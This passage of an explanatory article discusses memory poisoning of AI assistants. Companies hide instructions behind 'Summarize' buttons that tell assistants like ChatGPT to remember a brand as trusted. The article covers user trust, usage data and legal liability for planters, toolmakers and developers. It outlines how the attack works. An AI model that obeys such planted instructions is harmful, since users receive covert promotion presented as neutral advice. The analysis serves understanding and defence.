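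OpenAI's revenue, like Amazon's, depends on how reliable people think its service is. If it fixes a flaw without telling anyone, it avoids alarming users who weren't affected, but those who were don't learn that they should check their saved memories, where a planted note may remain after the fix. An AI company could avoid most of this conflict by notifying only the users whose saved memories it has reason to doubt, if its records let it identify them.

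The published figures don't show people abandoning assistants because of the known attacks. Digiday reports that the average daily user's time on ChatGPT fell 18.3%, from 25.2 to 20.6 minutes, between 2 March and 11 May 2026. The fall came shortly after both Microsoft's report on memory poisoning and OpenAI's introduction of ads, but the data don't link it to either. People may also have found answers faster or done more of their work in other products. ChatGPT's weekly users meanwhile grew to more than 1.2 billion by October, and AI referrals to shops kept rising.

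The attacks may have affected trust even though usage kept growing. Some people may have stopped asking ChatGPT for shopping advice while using it more for other things, which total usage figures wouldn't show. Most users have probably never heard of memory poisoning, so a widely reported case with many identifiable victims would be a better test of how people react.

### Who could be liable

The company that plants the instruction faces the most risk under consumer law. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also prohibit misleading practices. Both specifically ban fake reviews and paid promotion disguised as editorial content.

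False claims are the easiest to deal with. A company that says its cannabis gummies have no side effects is misleading consumers even if they first hear the claim from an assistant. An instruction to remember a website as a trusted source is harder to deal with, because it may not contain a false statement of fact. A regulator would probably have to argue that the company hid the promotion behind a button labelled as something else. The company could reply, as Markee does, that users could read the prompt before they sent it.

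The FTC also has a rule against buying and selling fake consumer reviews. It took effect in October 2024, with penalties of up to almost $52,000 per violation, according to UCLA Anderson Review, which doesn't mention any fines under it. A planted memory isn't obviously a consumer review, although one written as the user's own opinion comes closer. If the rule did apply, the penalty would depend on what counts as a violation. For a button with 1,000 clicks, the maximum could be about $52,000 if the button is one violation, or about $52 million if each click is.

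The legal position of toolmakers such as LLMrefs is less certain. The FTC has argued in other cases that a company can break the law by giving others the means to deceive consumers. A toolmaker could answer that its customers choose the wording and that a clearly labelled button deceives nobody. That defence would be weaker if the tool itself supplied a "Summarize" label and a hidden request to remember the brand. European and British rules focus on how businesses treat consumers, so they may be harder to apply to a toolmaker that deals only with other businesses.

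An assistant's developer faces more legal risk over its own statements than over a planted claim, which it didn't write. If OpenAI let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers while telling users that it didn't, that would be a straightforward case of deception. If a developer failed to stop an outsider's attack, a legal claim against it would probably depend on what it had promised about security and how long it had known about the flaw.

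OpenAI also has new duties in Europe that don't depend on anyone proving deception. On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under its Digital Services Act, the first chatbot with that status, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. OpenAI had four months to comply. It must identify and reduce several kinds of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, which under the act include consumer protection. Regulators could therefore ask how OpenAI prevents planted recommendations even if no user can show that one cost them money.

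Any regulator would first have to find the companies responsible. Microsoft didn't name them, and few victims are likely to complain. The best evidence may be the links behind the buttons, since each contains the full instruction.
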